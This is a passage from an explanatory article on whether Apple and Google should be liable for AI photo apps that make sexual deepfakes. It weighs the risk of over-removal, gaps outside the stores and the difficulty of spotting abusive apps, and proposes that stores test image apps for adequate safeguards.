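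The main argument against liability is that a store has little to lose by removing a harmless app. If a store faced a penalty for every sexual deepfake, its safest response would be to drop small photo editors. Tsai quotes Phillip Shoemaker, a former head of Apple's app review, on the developer of an AI photo app whose account Apple closed for dishonest conduct. Shoemaker says that Apple cited no app, date or screenshot in its letter. This is only the developer's side of the dispute, but a mistake would be severe because a developer who loses an account loses every app on it. Outside the European Union and Japan, developers have few other ways to put an app on an iPhone.

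Store liability would also have gaps, partly because nudify websites don't need a store. In the European Union and Japan, the April guidelines applied Apple's ban on hidden features, but not its ban on pornography, to iPhone apps that people get outside its store. The October changes extend removal to those other channels only for apps that facilitate human trafficking or the exploitation of children.

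The hardest practical question is which apps are abusive. Indicator's *Most faceswap apps in the Apple and Google stores could be used* quotes the description of one that could make sexual deepfakes: "Want to make your friends laugh? Then you've found the right app!" That description would suit a harmless app equally well. Many makers also seem careless rather than malicious. When the Tech Transparency Project got a nude picture from a Polish company's dress-up app, the company agreed that this was wrong and said it had updated the Android version the same day. A developer in Tokyo who built a chat app on Grok said he had no idea that it could produce such pictures. Grok's own app refused to undress anyone in the same test.

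A store can decide most of these cases by testing what an app does. If an image app undresses a woman in an AI-generated image on request, it lacks an adequate safeguard, whatever its maker intended. A nonprofit and a university team have run such tests by hand, so Apple and Google could run them before approving an image app and periodically afterwards. A law could require stores to run these tests and act promptly on complaints, and make them liable only if they neglected either duty. That would resemble the EU's exception for AI companies that take reasonable precautions, and it would give stores less reason to remove every photo editor.

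Such a test would not resolve the dispute over swimwear. One companion app refused to show a test subject topless but put her in a bikini, and its maker told the Tech Transparency Project that the filter had worked as designed. A lawyer for Reface defended its bikini templates as entertainment and parody, and said Google had found the app fully compliant with its policies. But Google's ban on suggestive poses by "minimally clothed" people could be read to prohibit such images. App makers will go on offering to dress strangers in bikinis until the stores decide whether this breaks their rules.
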